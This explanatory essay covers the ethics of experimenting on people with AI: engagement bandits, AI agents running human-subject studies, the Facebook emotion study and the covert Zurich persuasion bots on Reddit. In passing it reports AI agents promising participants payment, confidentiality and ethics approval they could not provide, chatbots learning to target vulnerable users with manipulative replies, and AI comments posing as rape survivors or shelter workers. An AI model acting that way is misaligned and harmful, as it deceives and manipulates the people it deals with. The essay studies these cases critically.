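|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed even split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Bandit, once A leads | 1,900 | 100 | 1,190 | 10 |

The last column is what researchers call regret. *Beyond ATE* (2025) describes it as the welfare lost by not always choosing the best option.

The algorithm can favour the worse option at first. Suppose that after 40 users, A has helped 10 of 20 and B, by luck, 12 of 20. The algorithm now favours B. Of the next 80 users, about 76 get B, and if B helps half of them, its record drops to 50 out of 96, or 52%. The other four get A by random choice. If A helps three of them, its record rises to 13 out of 24, or 54%, and A takes the lead. The early mistake means about seven fewer people are helped. Without the random picks, the algorithm might never have tried A again.

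More refined algorithms explore less as the evidence grows. One example is Thompson sampling, which Spotify's *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?* says tends to work best for websites. For each version, the program randomly draws a success rate that is plausible given the results so far, then uses the version with the highest draw. A version with few results is still chosen sometimes, but one that is clearly worse hardly ever is.

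Now suppose the tally counts users who kept talking instead of users who were helped. Reply A is a cliffhanger that keeps 60% of people talking, and reply B is a complete answer that keeps 50%. The bandit works as before, steering people away from the lower-scoring reply, which is now the complete answer. It gives the cliffhanger to 1,900 people, while a fixed split would give it to 1,000.

Such programs have been in public use for a decade. According to *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service* (2016), one had handled all the traffic on a personalised news site since January 2016 and raised clicks by 25%. An increase of that size would mean, for example, 5 clicks per 100 recommendations instead of 4. The figure doesn't measure whether readers were better informed.

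Spotify left bandits out of Confidence, its product for running experiments, because a bandit maximises one score, and a change that improves engagement might harm something else. A company can combine several measures into that score, but this helps only if the company anticipated the harm and can measure it quickly enough to update the bandit's tally.

### Who approves the trials, and who bears the risk?

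In the example, someone at the company wrote both replies and could have objected to the cliffhanger. If a language model writes the replies, the program may try some that no employee has read. Staff don't approve each trial, but they still approve the score and the rules for choosing, so they remain responsible for the results.

Many bandits also use information about the user, which makes them contextual bandits. Suppose a companion app can end a conversation with either a plain goodnight or a plea to stay. Among 90% of users, 60% return the next day after the goodnight and 50% after the plea. Among the other 10%, who mostly write alone late at night, 60% return after the goodnight and 80% after the plea. Across all users, the return rate is 60% for the goodnight and 53% for the plea, so an ordinary bandit settles on the goodnight. A contextual bandit that uses the time of day learns to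 send the plea to the late-night users, without anyone labeling them lonely or even intending to treat them differently.

*Ethical Bandits* (2017) proposes randomly hiding sensitive information from the program while it learns, to reduce discrimination against minorities. This would help less if a seemingly harmless detail revealed the same information. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned in training to target users by their favourite colour.

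Fairness also depends on who gets the bad options while the program is still learning. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) points out that it is unclear beforehand how a learning program will spread this burden across groups. If a program needs to try a bad reply on 50 people in each group to rule it out, it affects 0.5% of a group of 10,000 but 25% of a group of 200. In clinical trials, according to *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022), this burden also conflicts with the duty to give each patient the best available treatment.

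A bandit can run for as long as the product exists, whereas a fixed trial ends, at which point someone has to look at the results and can tell participants what happened. *bandits at fleet scale*, a vendor's account of its own messaging system, reports that the system kept sending alternatives in a fixed share of messages long after the winner was settled. For one onboarding email, a mediocre version made up about 82% of sends for six months, while better versions got too little traffic to show that they were better. The vendor was promoting its solution, but the example shows that an automatic experiment can run for months without stopping or finding the best option.

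Users may also be unable to find out what they received. *Beyond ATE* recounts that Amazon randomly varied the prices of DVDs in 2000, and customers were furious when they discovered that others had paid a different price. Those customers could compare prices, but chatbot users expect their conversations to differ, so comparing them may not reveal an experiment. Even the company needs good logs to tell a user what it tried on them. If it chose between two fixed replies and logged every choice, it can reconstruct which one the user got and with what probability. But if a model wrote the replies itself, the log holds only text, and someone has to decide afterwards which tactic each message represents.

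### The case for adapting

Defenders of adaptive designs can point to the table above. If an experiment will happen anyway, giving the worse reply to 100 people seems kinder than giving it to 1,000. Picard, an economist, suggests that letting an algorithm optimise who gets which treatment could be fairer to participants, particularly when it can match treatments to individuals. But Picard also sees a conflict between maximising each person's gain and treating groups fairly.

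This argument works only when the score measures something the participants want for themselves, so it fails for the cliffhanger. Adapting also makes the comparison less precise, because a bandit collects little data on the option it abandons. The margin of error for the difference between A and B is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 users on each reply, but about 10 with 1,900 on A and 100 on B. A company that later wanted to know whether the winning reply had harmed anyone would have only a small group to compare it with. It could keep a randomly chosen group on the old version, but then more people would get the option that seems worse.

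### AI agents that run studies on people

A bandit chooses among options it is given, but AI agents, which are language models that can use software to carry out tasks, can also choose the question, the design and the number of participants. In *Closing the empirical loop* (earlier titled *Virtuous Machines*), Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) describe a system of more than 50 agents that planned and analysed psychology studies. Most of the researchers worked for Explore Science, the company that owns the system.

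The agents recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants remembered visual details, compared rotated shapes and answered a questionnaire about mental imagery. Researchers had supplied these tasks, the participant information and the consent form, and an independent ethics committee had approved the research. The software could have launched the study by itself, but a person checked the settings and launched it. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants.

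The system produced three manuscripts. Computing cost about $114 per manuscript, and participants cost about $4,500. Only the first study collected data. The other two reused it, although the agents had calculated that the third needed 566 people, about twice as many as the data included. Expert reviewers praised the writing and much of the statistical work, but found misrepresented theories, contradictory participant numbers and claims that the data did not support. Wehr and colleagues also found that early mistakes tended to survive later automated checks, which suggests that a human reviewer is most useful before anyone is recruited.

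Agents at Stanford had more control over data collection. In *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), they launched nine online experiments, each with 40 people, in three independent series. Participants saw pairs of coin-flip sequences and chose the sequence in each pair that looked more random. The task took three and a half minutes and paid $1. After each round, the agents proposed new theories of how people judge randomness, then picked the pairs that would best distinguish between those theories.

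They scored each possible pair by its expected information gain:

EIG = H(before) − average H(after)

H measures uncertainty about which theory is right. If two theories are equally likely, and one predicts that everybody will choose the left sequence while the other predicts the right, a single answer shows which theory is right and the gain is at its maximum. If both predict that 70% will choose the left, the answer can't distinguish them and the gain is zero. Unlike a bandit, this program is rewarded only for what a participant's reaction reveals about the theories, not for the reaction itself. Its objective also leaves out the participant's welfare.

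Prystawski and colleagues protected participants by restricting what the agents could change. The university's ethics board had approved the research. Software automatically inserted the approved consent page, and the agents were not allowed to write their own. They also had to keep the instructions and layout the same and change only the sequences. An ethics board can approve a program's experiments in advance if it can review everything the program is allowed to do. That is easy with sequences of at most eight coin flips, but a chatbot's possible replies have no such limit.

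The researchers made the main mistake when merging files, which left the agents with two conflicting templates, one of which didn't randomise which sequence appeared on the left. They inspected the code and found that the agents had always used the correct template. The three series ended with different explanations of human judgement, though these made similar predictions.

The AI Village, a project that gives AI agents computers, internet access and a group chat, tried the same thing with far fewer restrictions. In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky describes how six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on people. They chose to study how much people trust recommendations from AI. In their plans, they promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which they could provide. The project's staff asked them to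 reconsider. GPT-5 also drafted a survey that falsely promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board, but never shared it.

According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, an AI-written summary that may contain errors, the agents then removed the promise of confidentiality and warned people that their answers would be public. They collected 39 of the 126 planned responses. They discovered only afterwards that they had never built the step that assigned people to the 18 versions, so they had run a survey rather than an experiment.

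The people who answered chose to take part, but without the staff, they might have agreed because of false promises. Research invitations usually mention payment and ethics approval, and the models probably copied that form without having either. The agents don't seem to have been trying to exploit anyone, but a participant would still have been misled. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but competence at running an experiment doesn't give an agent permission to run it.

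*AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in science, describes a larger trial in which AI managed recruitment, random assignment, treatment and data collection for 1,193 people.

### Does a chatbot probe the person it is talking to?

A chatbot could also probe a user within a single conversation by saying something at least partly to find out how the person reacts, then using what it learns to influence them. This goes beyond adapting to the user. A good tutor adapts by trying another explanation when the first one fails, and most users would want a chatbot to do the same.

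Researchers can build systems that adapt in this way. Slides from the National Academies describe studies in which an AI's instructions depend partly on what the participant has done so far. In one test by Williams and colleagues, a trained chatbot used only the conversation to identify which simulated users would reward harmful replies, though it made many mistakes. These examples are evidence of language models' capabilities and do not show how commercial chatbots treat their users.

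De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies to goodbyes in deployed companion apps, but they recorded each app's reply to a single farewell, so their study can't show whether the app would have changed tactics if the first one had failed. At Chai, a reward model chose among four drafts for each message, using patterns learned from earlier users. This method selects for engagement within a conversation, but it doesn't require the chatbot to experiment on the current user.

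In a bandit problem, exploring is useful only if enough rounds remain to use what it reveals. A chatbot that probes its users should therefore try more varied tactics at the start of a long conversation than when it has one message left. A tester could check this by running the same simulated user through both situations. The tester could then change which tactic the user responds to and see whether the chatbot's later messages change accordingly. A chatbot that passed both tests would be behaving like an experimenter, whether or not it had anything like an intention to experiment.

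One conversation usually contains too little information to detect small differences between tactics. Suppose a friendly tone gets the desired reaction 60% of the time and a neutral tone 50%. After ten tries of each, the neutral tone will look better about a quarter of the time. A chatbot could still detect a tactic that worked dramatically well, or start from what it had learned about similar people. With a memory of past conversations, it could also combine results across them. After 500 tries of each tone, the neutral one would look better less than once in a thousand times, provided the user kept responding to each tone at the same rate.

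## Is it wrong to experiment on users without asking them?

Chatbot companies treat accepting the terms of service as permission to experiment on users. Medical and psychological researchers in the United States work under stricter principles, which followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study. Researchers in that study watched syphilis progress untreated in poor black men and withheld an effective treatment long after it became widely available.

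*The Belmont Report*, issued by a US national commission in 1979, set out the three principles that Bird and colleagues applied to automatic experiments: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons also requires protecting people who can't decide for themselves, such as young children. Beneficence includes increasing the likely benefits as well as reducing the risks. Justice concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. The commission warned against recruiting people because they are easy to reach, or because illness or poverty makes them easy to manipulate.

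The duty to ask for consent comes mainly from respect for persons. Consent counts only if people receive the relevant information, understand it and agree freely. The Belmont Report suggested telling them as much as a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know, meaning someone who doesn't need the procedure and is deciding whether to help with the research. Terms of service that almost nobody reads don't meet this standard.

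The Belmont Report still allows researchers to withhold some information if the study requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing people where appropriate. Researchers must answer direct questions truthfully, and they may not withhold information merely because disclosing it would be inconvenient. By this standard, a company could ask users to join a test of its chatbot's personality without telling them what it had changed.

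It is less clear that the principles apply to product tests. The commission distinguished research, which tests a hypothesis to gain general knowledge, from practice, which aims solely to help a particular patient or client. An A/B test fits neither description well, because the company tests a hypothesis, but mostly to learn about its own product. The commission also declined to make policy on "social experimentation". Its reasons for asking people's permission apply to chatbot users too, but it didn't rule on tests like these.

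### What the Common Rule covers

The Common Rule, a federal regulation, turns these principles into duties. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), it applies to research on people that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that pays for its own tests is normally exempt, regardless of how they affect its users.

Many company tests also fall outside its definition of research, a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two versions of its chatbot can say it is only making a product decision. That claim is harder to defend if its staff then publish the result as a finding about human emotions.

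The Common Rule's definition of a human subject can cover chatbot users. It includes anyone whose surroundings a researcher manipulates for research purposes to collect and analyse information about them. If a university used a federal grant to study how flattery affects chatbot users, those users would be human subjects. But a company could give its own users the same replies without the Common Rule applying.

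Even for research that it covers, the Common Rule doesn't always require consent. An ethics board may waive it if all of these conditions hold:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
4. The waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare.
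5. Researchers will give people more information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. This standard is hard to apply to chatbots because many people already use a flattering one every day, so a company could argue that a slightly more flattering one adds no unusual risk.

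Under the regulation, boards should also not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. For a company test, those effects may matter most. Trying a more habit-forming chatbot on 20,000 people for a week might do little harm, but the company would use the result to decide whether to give it to millions. Extending the Common Rule to companies might therefore not prevent a release like HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT.

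### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The most disputed test of this kind is the Facebook experiment mentioned earlier, in which the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 people from 11 to 18 January 2012. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University at the time.

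In one experiment, Facebook hid some of the positive posts by people's friends from their feeds, and in the other it hid some of the negative ones. A program classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time a person loaded their feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. They could still find the post on the friend's page, and direct messages were unaffected.

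Hiding posts also makes a feed shorter, so each experiment needed its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. For instance, 46.8% of all posts contained positive words, so someone who lost 10% of positive posts lost about 4.7% of their feed. The matching control group lost 4.7% of posts of any kind. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something during the week, and the researchers compared the words in those posts.

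| Posts hidden | Positive words, as a share of all words written | Negative words, as a share of all words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.1 percentage points lower | 0.04 points higher |
| Negative | 0.06 points higher | 0.07 points lower |

None of the effects was larger than 0.02 standard deviations. People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook hid their friends' positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones.

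Kramer and colleagues argued that such small effects still matter. They estimated that in early 2013 even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. This makes it awkward to defend the study by saying its effects were trivial. An average can also hide larger effects on a few people, such as those with depression. The only selection requirement the paper gives is that people viewed Facebook in English, and it doesn't mention excluding anyone who might be vulnerable.

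But the study isn't good evidence that Facebook made anyone unhappy. Someone might leave out a cheerful word because their friends seem gloomy, without feeling any worse. According to Puschmann and Bozdag's *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (2014), the word-counting software came from clinical research on diaries and other longer texts. It may therefore have misjudged short posts.

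The paper says that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts before opening an account, and that this amounted to informed consent. Just before that, it explains that no researcher had read anyone's posts, which protects people's privacy but has nothing to do with whether they agreed to have their feeds altered.

Cornell's ethics board decided that the project did not fall under the university's programme for protecting research participants, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. But the paper credits all three researchers with designing the research. Polonioli and colleagues describe the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's worry about "IRB laundering", in which academics avoid ethics review by working with a company. The paper doesn't suggest that this was anyone's motive, but the arrangement allowed two university researchers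 to help design a study that their university's board didn't oversee.

In July 2014, the editor-in-chief of PNAS published a formal warning to readers, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), but the journal did not retract the paper. He wrote that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. But PNAS expects its authors to follow the rule, and he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

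### The case for testing without asking

Companies change their products whether or not they test the changes. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million users, and a planned update has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would seriously harm one user in 1,000. Releasing it to everyone would harm 10,000 people on average (10% of 100,000). Trying it on 25,000 people first would harm two or three on average, and the company could cancel the release if the test revealed the danger. If the test had an 80% chance of doing so, the average number of people harmed would fall from 10,000 to about 2,000.

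This argument depends on the company looking for harm. If it counts only return visits, it may release the update anyway, and the expected number stays near 10,000. The comparison also leaves out options such as keeping the current version or testing the update on people who have agreed to take part.

Facebook's defenders can make a similar point. Before the study, some researchers thought that reading about other people's happiness made users feel worse. If they had been right, the ordinary feed, which Facebook was already showing to everybody, would have been the harmful one.

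Michelle Meyer and colleagues argue that people's objections to experiments are inconsistent. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) describes some of their scenarios. In one, separate groups of participants judged a hospital that printed safety reminders for doctors on badges, one that printed them on posters, and one that tested both. Participants rated the test as less appropriate than either policy alone. The same happened with a doctor who gave all his patients drug A, gave them all drug B, or chose between the drugs at random for a year to see which worked better. Participants had no information favoring either drug.

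Such objections can leave users worse off. Meyer and colleagues mention Pearson Education, which tested encouraging messages in its teaching software. Students who didn't get the messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had foreseen the public's reaction to the test, it might have followed its instincts and given everyone the worse version, with the messages.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the statistics. They report that correcting a mistake in the analysis removed the effect in all seven scenarios they tested, out of nine in the original paper. Averages can mislead here. In an invented example, half of the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 1, and the other half do the reverse, so each policy averages 3. If everybody rates the test 2, it looks less popular than either policy, even though every participant prefers it to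 the policy they like least.

The same three researchers had run six studies of how people judge corporate experiments. When participants accepted every version being tested, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception or nobody had consented. When they found one version unacceptable, they objected to the experiment, but less than to giving everyone that version.

Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, report that Mazar and colleagues reproduced the original experiment aversion effect but concluded from six modified studies that it was neither general nor robust. Bas and colleagues argue that those studies changed too much, for instance by asking people to judge several hospitals rather than one. The original scenarios seem to produce the effect, but how far it extends to other experiments is uncertain.

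Surveys like these can't settle whether such tests are right, because the participants were judging descriptions of tests, not tests run on them. But the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest a practical check, which is for a company to ask before a test whether users would object if everyone got the worst version being tested. HH would have failed this check, because many users complained as soon as OpenAI released it.

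### The case against

According to *Emotional Contagion*, from the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the two main complaints about the Facebook study were that users had agreed only to the standard terms and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics.

Grimmelmann argued that Facebook had not effectively met the legal requirements for consent. As Puschmann and Bozdag quote him, researchers must at least describe the research, disclose foreseeable risks, name someone who can answer questions, and let people opt out without penalty. Facebook's terms did mention research to improve the site, but experts disagreed about whether that covered altering feeds to study emotions. Another critic, Mary DeRosa, accepted that some users would knowingly have agreed to such a study, but doubted that any actually had.

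Researchers often reply that people behave differently when they know about an experiment. Grimmelmann answers that if this could outweigh consent, "informed consent would never be viable". His claim is too strong, because the Common Rule lets a board waive consent when a study would otherwise be impracticable. But the board must also find that the risk is minimal and that the waiver won't harm people's rights. Facebook had no independent board to make those judgements.

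Hancock, one of the researchers on the Facebook study, later suggested that companies explain a study when it ends and give contact details for the researchers or an ombudsman. He considered it unrealistic to ask in advance because online experiments are so common. Another suggestion was to email participants the results, with links to the happy and sad posts they had missed. Telling people afterwards would let them complain, and perhaps have their data deleted, but it would be too late for them to refuse. It works best for short tests that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

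Many critics also object that the company gains while its users bear the risk. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, quotes the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who points out that academics must follow ethical rules even when they want to help the people they study, while companies have no such obligation even when they aim to profit at their users' expense. Mollen finds no meaningful difference between universities and companies that would justify this and wants similar rules for both.

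Equal treatment could also mean relaxing the rules for academics. Some ethicists think research is oddly over-regulated, since a scientist needs approval for an interview that a journalist could do without it. But Mollen also argues for common rules because researchers and companies work together. If only the university has to protect participants, the partners can leave the risky part to the company.

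Some tests are worse because they influence what people feel or believe. According to Puschmann and Bozdag, the dating site OkCupid told some pairs with a compatibility score of 20% that they were a 90% match, and told some good matches the opposite. Bad matches who thought they were good ones exchanged nearly as many messages as real good matches. Facebook had hidden some true posts, but OkCupid gave people false information about the thing they had asked it for. A chatbot company can do something similar by testing more flattering advice. Flattery is harder for users to work around than a badly placed button, because they can't easily discount praise that they take for an honest opinion.

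Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* that nearly 40% of the social media users he and his colleagues surveyed valued transparency most, a larger share than chose any other factor, including the research's purpose and effects. He adds that many people were troubled by experimenters who deploy bots or send private messages. Chatbot tests share some of those features, although users at least know they are talking to a program. Disclosure alone might not satisfy everyone, because about 60% of those surveyed valued something else most.

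### Three chatbot tests

A hypothetical company runs three tests. The first moves the menu in its app, the second gives some users a warmer chatbot for a month, and the third compares two ways of replying to people who say they are thinking of harming themselves.

| | New layout | Warmer personality | Replies to people in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | Annoyance and lost time | Misplaced trust, bad decisions, unhealthy attachment | Serious injury or death |
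| Can the company undo it? | Yes | It can restore the old chatbot, but not reverse users' decisions | No, if someone comes to harm |
| Who is at risk | Few people | Mainly people who are lonely or rely on the chatbot | Almost everyone in the test |
| Likely aim | Ease of use | Satisfaction, or more use | Safety |

Asking permission for the new layout seems excessive. The risk is no greater than in daily life, and users would have to answer so many requests that they would stop reading them. A public notice that the company tests layouts, with a way to opt out, respects people enough. But this depends on what the layout does. If it hides the link to a crisis line or makes it harder to cancel a subscription, some users could suffer serious harm or lose money, and the company would no longer be testing for their benefit.

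The warmer personality is harder to judge. Most people would probably enjoy it or not notice, and the company may believe it is an improvement. But warmth can increase sycophancy, and a month is long enough for somebody to act on bad advice. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* says A/B tests usually carry minimal risk, but sensibly recommends consent or debriefing for sensitive subjects and for methods that people might consider manipulative. To get consent, the company could invite a random sample of users to join a test of the chatbot's personality, then randomly assign those who accept. The comparison between the groups would still be fair, although people who accept may differ from those who don't.

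Such an invitation can't list every risk, because the company runs the test partly to discover them. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whose work Puschmann and Bozdag discuss, asks how anyone can rationally consent to unknown hazards. A company can still tell people that they are in an experiment, describe the risks it suspects, let them leave at any time and inform them when it ends. Van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment also include protecting vulnerable people and expanding the experiment carefully. A company might begin with a few hundred adults and read their answers, with their permission, before inviting thousands.

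How much consent a company should seek depends on the product and the aim. A one-day test of friendlier greetings in a programming assistant is close to a test of page layout. A month-long test in a companion app that measures success by time spent in the app needs much more than a notice, because the users most likely to spend more time there may be the ones the test harms. Testing a colder personality could require the same care if users have come to depend on the old one.

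Refusing to run an experiment on people in distress can be more dangerous than running it. Suppose nobody knows whether a chatbot should give the number of a crisis line at once or first ask what has happened. Without a test, every distressed user may get the worse reply. Under the Common Rule, ethics boards are to count only the risks that come from the research, not those of treatment people would have received anyway. If clinicians consider both replies acceptable, choosing between them at random may add little risk.

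But someone in a crisis is in no state to read a consent form, and showing one could delay help. The company could instead ask adults in advance, during ordinary use of the chatbot, whether they would take part if they were ever in distress. It should also have outside clinicians and an independent ethics board approve both replies. People outside the product team should follow the results and stop the test if one reply looks dangerous. With these protections, the test could be justified. Testing a reply that withholds the number to see whether people keep talking would be wrong, even if they had consented months earlier.

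### Can companies review their own tests?

Calo proposed that companies set up consumer subject review boards, modelled on university ethics boards. Before anyone took part in a test, the board could ask whether staff planned to measure harm as well as return visits. The weakness is that each company would run its own board. The Common Rule requires an ethics board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. It also bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. Employees whose pay depends on the product's growth would have a conflicting interest in almost every test.

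Later in 2014, Facebook announced a review panel made up of its own staff. People who know the product can often spot risks that an outsider would miss. But users can't tell just from knowing a panel exists whether it ever refuses a test. A company could publish how many tests its panel had reviewed, changed and stopped, without revealing what the tests were about.

No board could discuss every test at a company that runs a thousand at once. If five members spent half an hour on each, they would need 2,500 hours between them. The company needs a quick way to decide which tests the board should see. Polonioli and colleagues offer the staff who run tests a list of questions based on four principles from medical ethics: autonomy, fairness, avoiding harm and doing good. Staff could use it to let the layout test through and send the other two to the board.

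Polonioli and colleagues acknowledge that the four principles aren't ranked. If telling people about the warmer chatbot would spoil a test that might protect millions, autonomy favours telling them, but doing good may favour secrecy. Their idea of "ethical guardrails" is more specific. Companies already monitor measures such as revenue during a test so that a change doesn't damage the business. They could also monitor signs of harm, and stop the test if these became more common. For a chatbot, this might mean checking a sample of answers for flattery and asking users how much they rely on it. Staff would have to set the limits beforehand, or they could explain away a bad result when the usage figures looked good.

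Polonioli and colleagues also describe proposals by Benbunan-Fich, including a consent tool like websites' cookie banners and an independent user advocacy board to hear complaints. Many people would probably dismiss a consent banner as quickly as they accept the terms of service. A setting for joining personality tests, off by default, would give better evidence of agreement. The advocacy board would be independent, unlike an internal panel, but users could complain about a test only if they knew it had taken place.

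Independent approval isn't enough by itself, since the Zurich researchers who posted covertly on Reddit said they had it. Straub calls relying on self-regulation wishful thinking and wants the public involved from the start, for example through citizen juries. A jury of users couldn't review a thousand tests a year, but it could decide which kinds of test need permission, including whether making an AI's personality warmer should count as a product improvement or as an experiment on people's feelings.

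## How can researchers study AI influence on real people ethically?

The researchers who posted covertly on Reddit's r/changemyview wanted to know whether AI could persuade people who didn't realise they were dealing with it. Forum members can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, even partly, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

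The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, covers 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, the experiment worked like this:

1. Software randomly assigned the post to one of three arms. In the generic arm, language models saw only the post. In the personalised arm, they also got a profile that another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned arm, the reply came from a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.
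2. The program produced 16 possible replies, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament.
3. A researcher checked the reply for harmful or unethical content.
4. An account that looked like an ordinary member's posted it, after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

Many of the AI's replies included made-up personal details. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a man who had suffered statutory rape at 15, and another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released, and found that 657 of them (43%) claimed a personal identity or experience. Researchers had supposedly read every comment before it was posted, so they either missed hundreds of false claims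 or didn't consider them harmful.

The summary reports these success rates:

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| People on the forum | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers describe the AI as three to six times more persuasive than people, but they randomly assigned posts only among the three kinds of AI, not between AI and people. The human figure is the share of ordinary direct replies that earned a delta, including careless ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16. More impressively, the personalised AI also did better than 98% of the members who had already earned many deltas. However, the percentages rest on only 478 posts, because the researchers discarded the 583 that authors or moderators had since deleted. They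 don't explain in the summary whether they also discarded human comments on deleted posts.

We can learn little about personalisation from the randomised comparison. The success rate was about one percentage point higher with profiling, well within the margin of error. If the 478 posts were split evenly, each arm had about 159, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more. By the formula used earlier for a test of harm, confirming a rise from 16.8% to 18% would take over 15,000 posts per arm. The experiment therefore had little chance of detecting an effect of profiling, its most intrusive part, unless that effect was very large.

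### What the ethics committee could and could not do

According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the project went to an ethics committee at the University of Zurich in April 2024. The Reddit experiment was one of four planned studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, and the committee considered it "exceptionally challenging". According to *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully follow the platform's rules.

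The researchers told participants nothing beforehand and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The committee could not stop them because its assessments are recommendations without legal force. Yet the researchers presented the study in their summary as approved by the committee, and they told forum members that the committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical. Researchers can thus use the approval of such a committee to support a study even though the committee cannot enforce its conditions.

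It is also unclear who supervised the work. The university told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that it was not responsible for the Reddit study because the lead researcher started it after leaving the university in September 2024. But the moderators said the university had given the principal investigator a formal warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

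The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators said they would have refused permission, and they told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands against the researchers and the university. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told the Washington Post that the experiment had left him feeling violated, although he thought the researchers meant well (Ho, in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

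The moderators asked the university to block publication. The university first replied that it had no power to do so, that the risks were minimal, and that the insights were important. Within days, it announced that the researchers had themselves decided not to publish. The researchers later apologised. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

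### Would disclosure have spoiled the test?

The researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary". They pointed out that most earlier experiments used paid participants in artificial conversations. A real propagandist would not ask for consent, so studying people who have consented might give a false picture of the danger.

There is good evidence that how much a chatbot persuades people depends on the setting. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without saying it was trying to persuade. Another behaved normally for eight weeks, then held one openly persuasive conversation. The stealthy chatbot shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36,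 about ten times as much. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

The Zurich team was right that ordinary persuasion experiments can mislead, though Kalla's results suggest that these experiments exaggerate the danger. But Kalla studied stealthy persuasion by giving participants a chatbot built for the study. Researchers using this design can recruit people for a study of chatbots without telling them what their chatbot will argue, so they don't need to enter a forum that has banned their method.

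Researchers could also have studied parts of the Zurich team's question without a live forum. They could test whether AI writes better arguments than forum members by taking old posts and asking volunteers who share the posters' opinions to read both kinds of reply. OpenAI has used a downloaded copy of r/changemyview to test its models' persuasiveness without posting anything. Researchers can test whether people react differently when they know the writer is an AI by varying the label. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study that did this with 1,601 Americans. Policy arguments changed opinions by nearly 10 points on average, with no meaningful difference between arguments labelled as AI, labelled as human or left unlabelled. That is evidence against the claim that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, although a reader might care more about the label when the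 writer claims to be a rape survivor.

Without a live test, the researchers could not have learned whether a real forum notices AI accounts. They report that no member raised a concern about AI during the experiment. But they also said that 21 of their first 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning that other members could not see their posts, so the platform's defences did catch some accounts. The moderators might have refused any version of this test, and a community is entitled to refuse even when that leaves a scientific question unanswered.

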